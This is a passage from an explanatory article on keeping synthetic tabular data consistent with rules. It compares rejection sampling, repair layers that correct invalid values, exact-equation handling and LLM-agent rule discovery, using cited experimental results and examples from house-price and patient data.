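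Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, tested rejection sampling with five generators on five datasets. In 13 of the 25 combinations, more than half of the rows broke at least one rule. On the house sales dataset, every row from all five generators broke a rule, and rejection produced no valid rows in 24 hours. On the other four datasets, it took 2.5 to 22 times as long as ordinary generation.

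They also trained classifiers on the artificial data and tested them on real data. Rejection lowered the F1 score, here a measure of the classifiers' accuracy, in 17 of 20 cases. In one case it fell from 0.33 to 0.02, although only about 17% of the rows broke a rule. This could happen if most of the rejected rows came from a rare class, like the boys in the example.

The number of draws needed to get a valid row can grow very quickly with the number of rules. If a row has a 90% chance of satisfying each of 20 unrelated rules, about one row in eight satisfies all of them. With 100 such rules, it is one in 38,000. *JANUS* (2026) also finds that the number of draws grows exponentially as constraints become tighter. Its method builds rows that satisfy the constraints from the start. It did so in all 523 experiments, with a fidelity score about 5% below the best possible one.

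Rejection fails if a rule requires continuous numbers to satisfy an exact equation, such as total income equalling wages plus benefits. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) proves that a generator with a continuous distribution satisfies such an equation with probability zero, so no number of draws is enough. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) instead calculates any value that the others determine, and uses rejection only for inequalities. The same approach would work for the travel data. In the CLAP and Transformer version, 321 of the 162,588 artificial people had trips that contradicted their travel status, and a program could delete the trips of those who were supposed to have stayed at home.

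### Repairing rows

Stoian and Giunchiglia's own method adds a final layer to the generator that corrects invalid values. The layer goes through the columns in a fixed order, keeps each value that is valid given the earlier ones, and moves any other value to the nearest permitted one. For example, one rule in the house data requires a price above $400,000 in two expensive ZIP codes. If ZIP code comes before price in the order and the model generates a price of $350,000 for a house in one of them, the layer raises the price to the limit. The correction depends on the rule, not on any particular house in the training data.

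The layer must also derive rules that the written ones imply. For example, if a patient's average haemoglobin has to lie between the minimum and the maximum, the minimum can't exceed the maximum, or no average would be valid. The layer derives these rules once, before training, but there can be very many of them.

In the tests, no row broke a rule after correction, and generating 1,000 rows took less than a quarter of a second. The F1 score was higher with the layer than without it in 19 of 20 cases. An earlier layer, from *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024), handles only linear inequalities, so it can't express if-then rules like the one about prices. With that layer, more than half of the rows still broke a rule in five of the 25 cases in the same tests.

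Correcting a row can make it valid without making it realistic. Many houses may end up at exactly the $400,000 minimum, though real prices in those ZIP codes vary widely above it. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* makes a similar objection to layers that make such corrections, which guarantee that a value is on the right side of a limit but don't reproduce how far from it real values lie.

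### When the rules come from the data

Strict rules can also exclude real people, such as the child actors mentioned earlier. Abbasi and colleagues chose soft penalties partly because strict constraints may prevent a model from recovering rare but valid combinations. They acknowledge that soft penalties do not guarantee that the model will remove impossible people or recover missing ones.

*Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) automates the slow work of writing the rules. Language-model agents propose equations, inequalities and logical rules, check them against the whole table and use counterexamples to revise them. A separate program then repairs the output of an unmodified generator. The repaired data had no measured violations of the rules that were kept and applied, and the distributions of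 single columns stayed largely the same. On most datasets, the repaired data were also more useful for training other models.

But a rule without exceptions in the training data may still be false. In the ten-patient file, every woman over 65 has diabetes and no working-age woman is a pilot. An agent with general knowledge might reject both rules, but a less obvious coincidence in a hospital's file could pass every check. Enforcing that rule would remove combinations that occur in reality but not in the file, and could bring the output closer to the training records again. Adding a single patient may also be enough to remove such a rule. If the hospital admitted one woman over 65 without diabetes, the diabetes rule would no longer restrict the artificial records of women that age.
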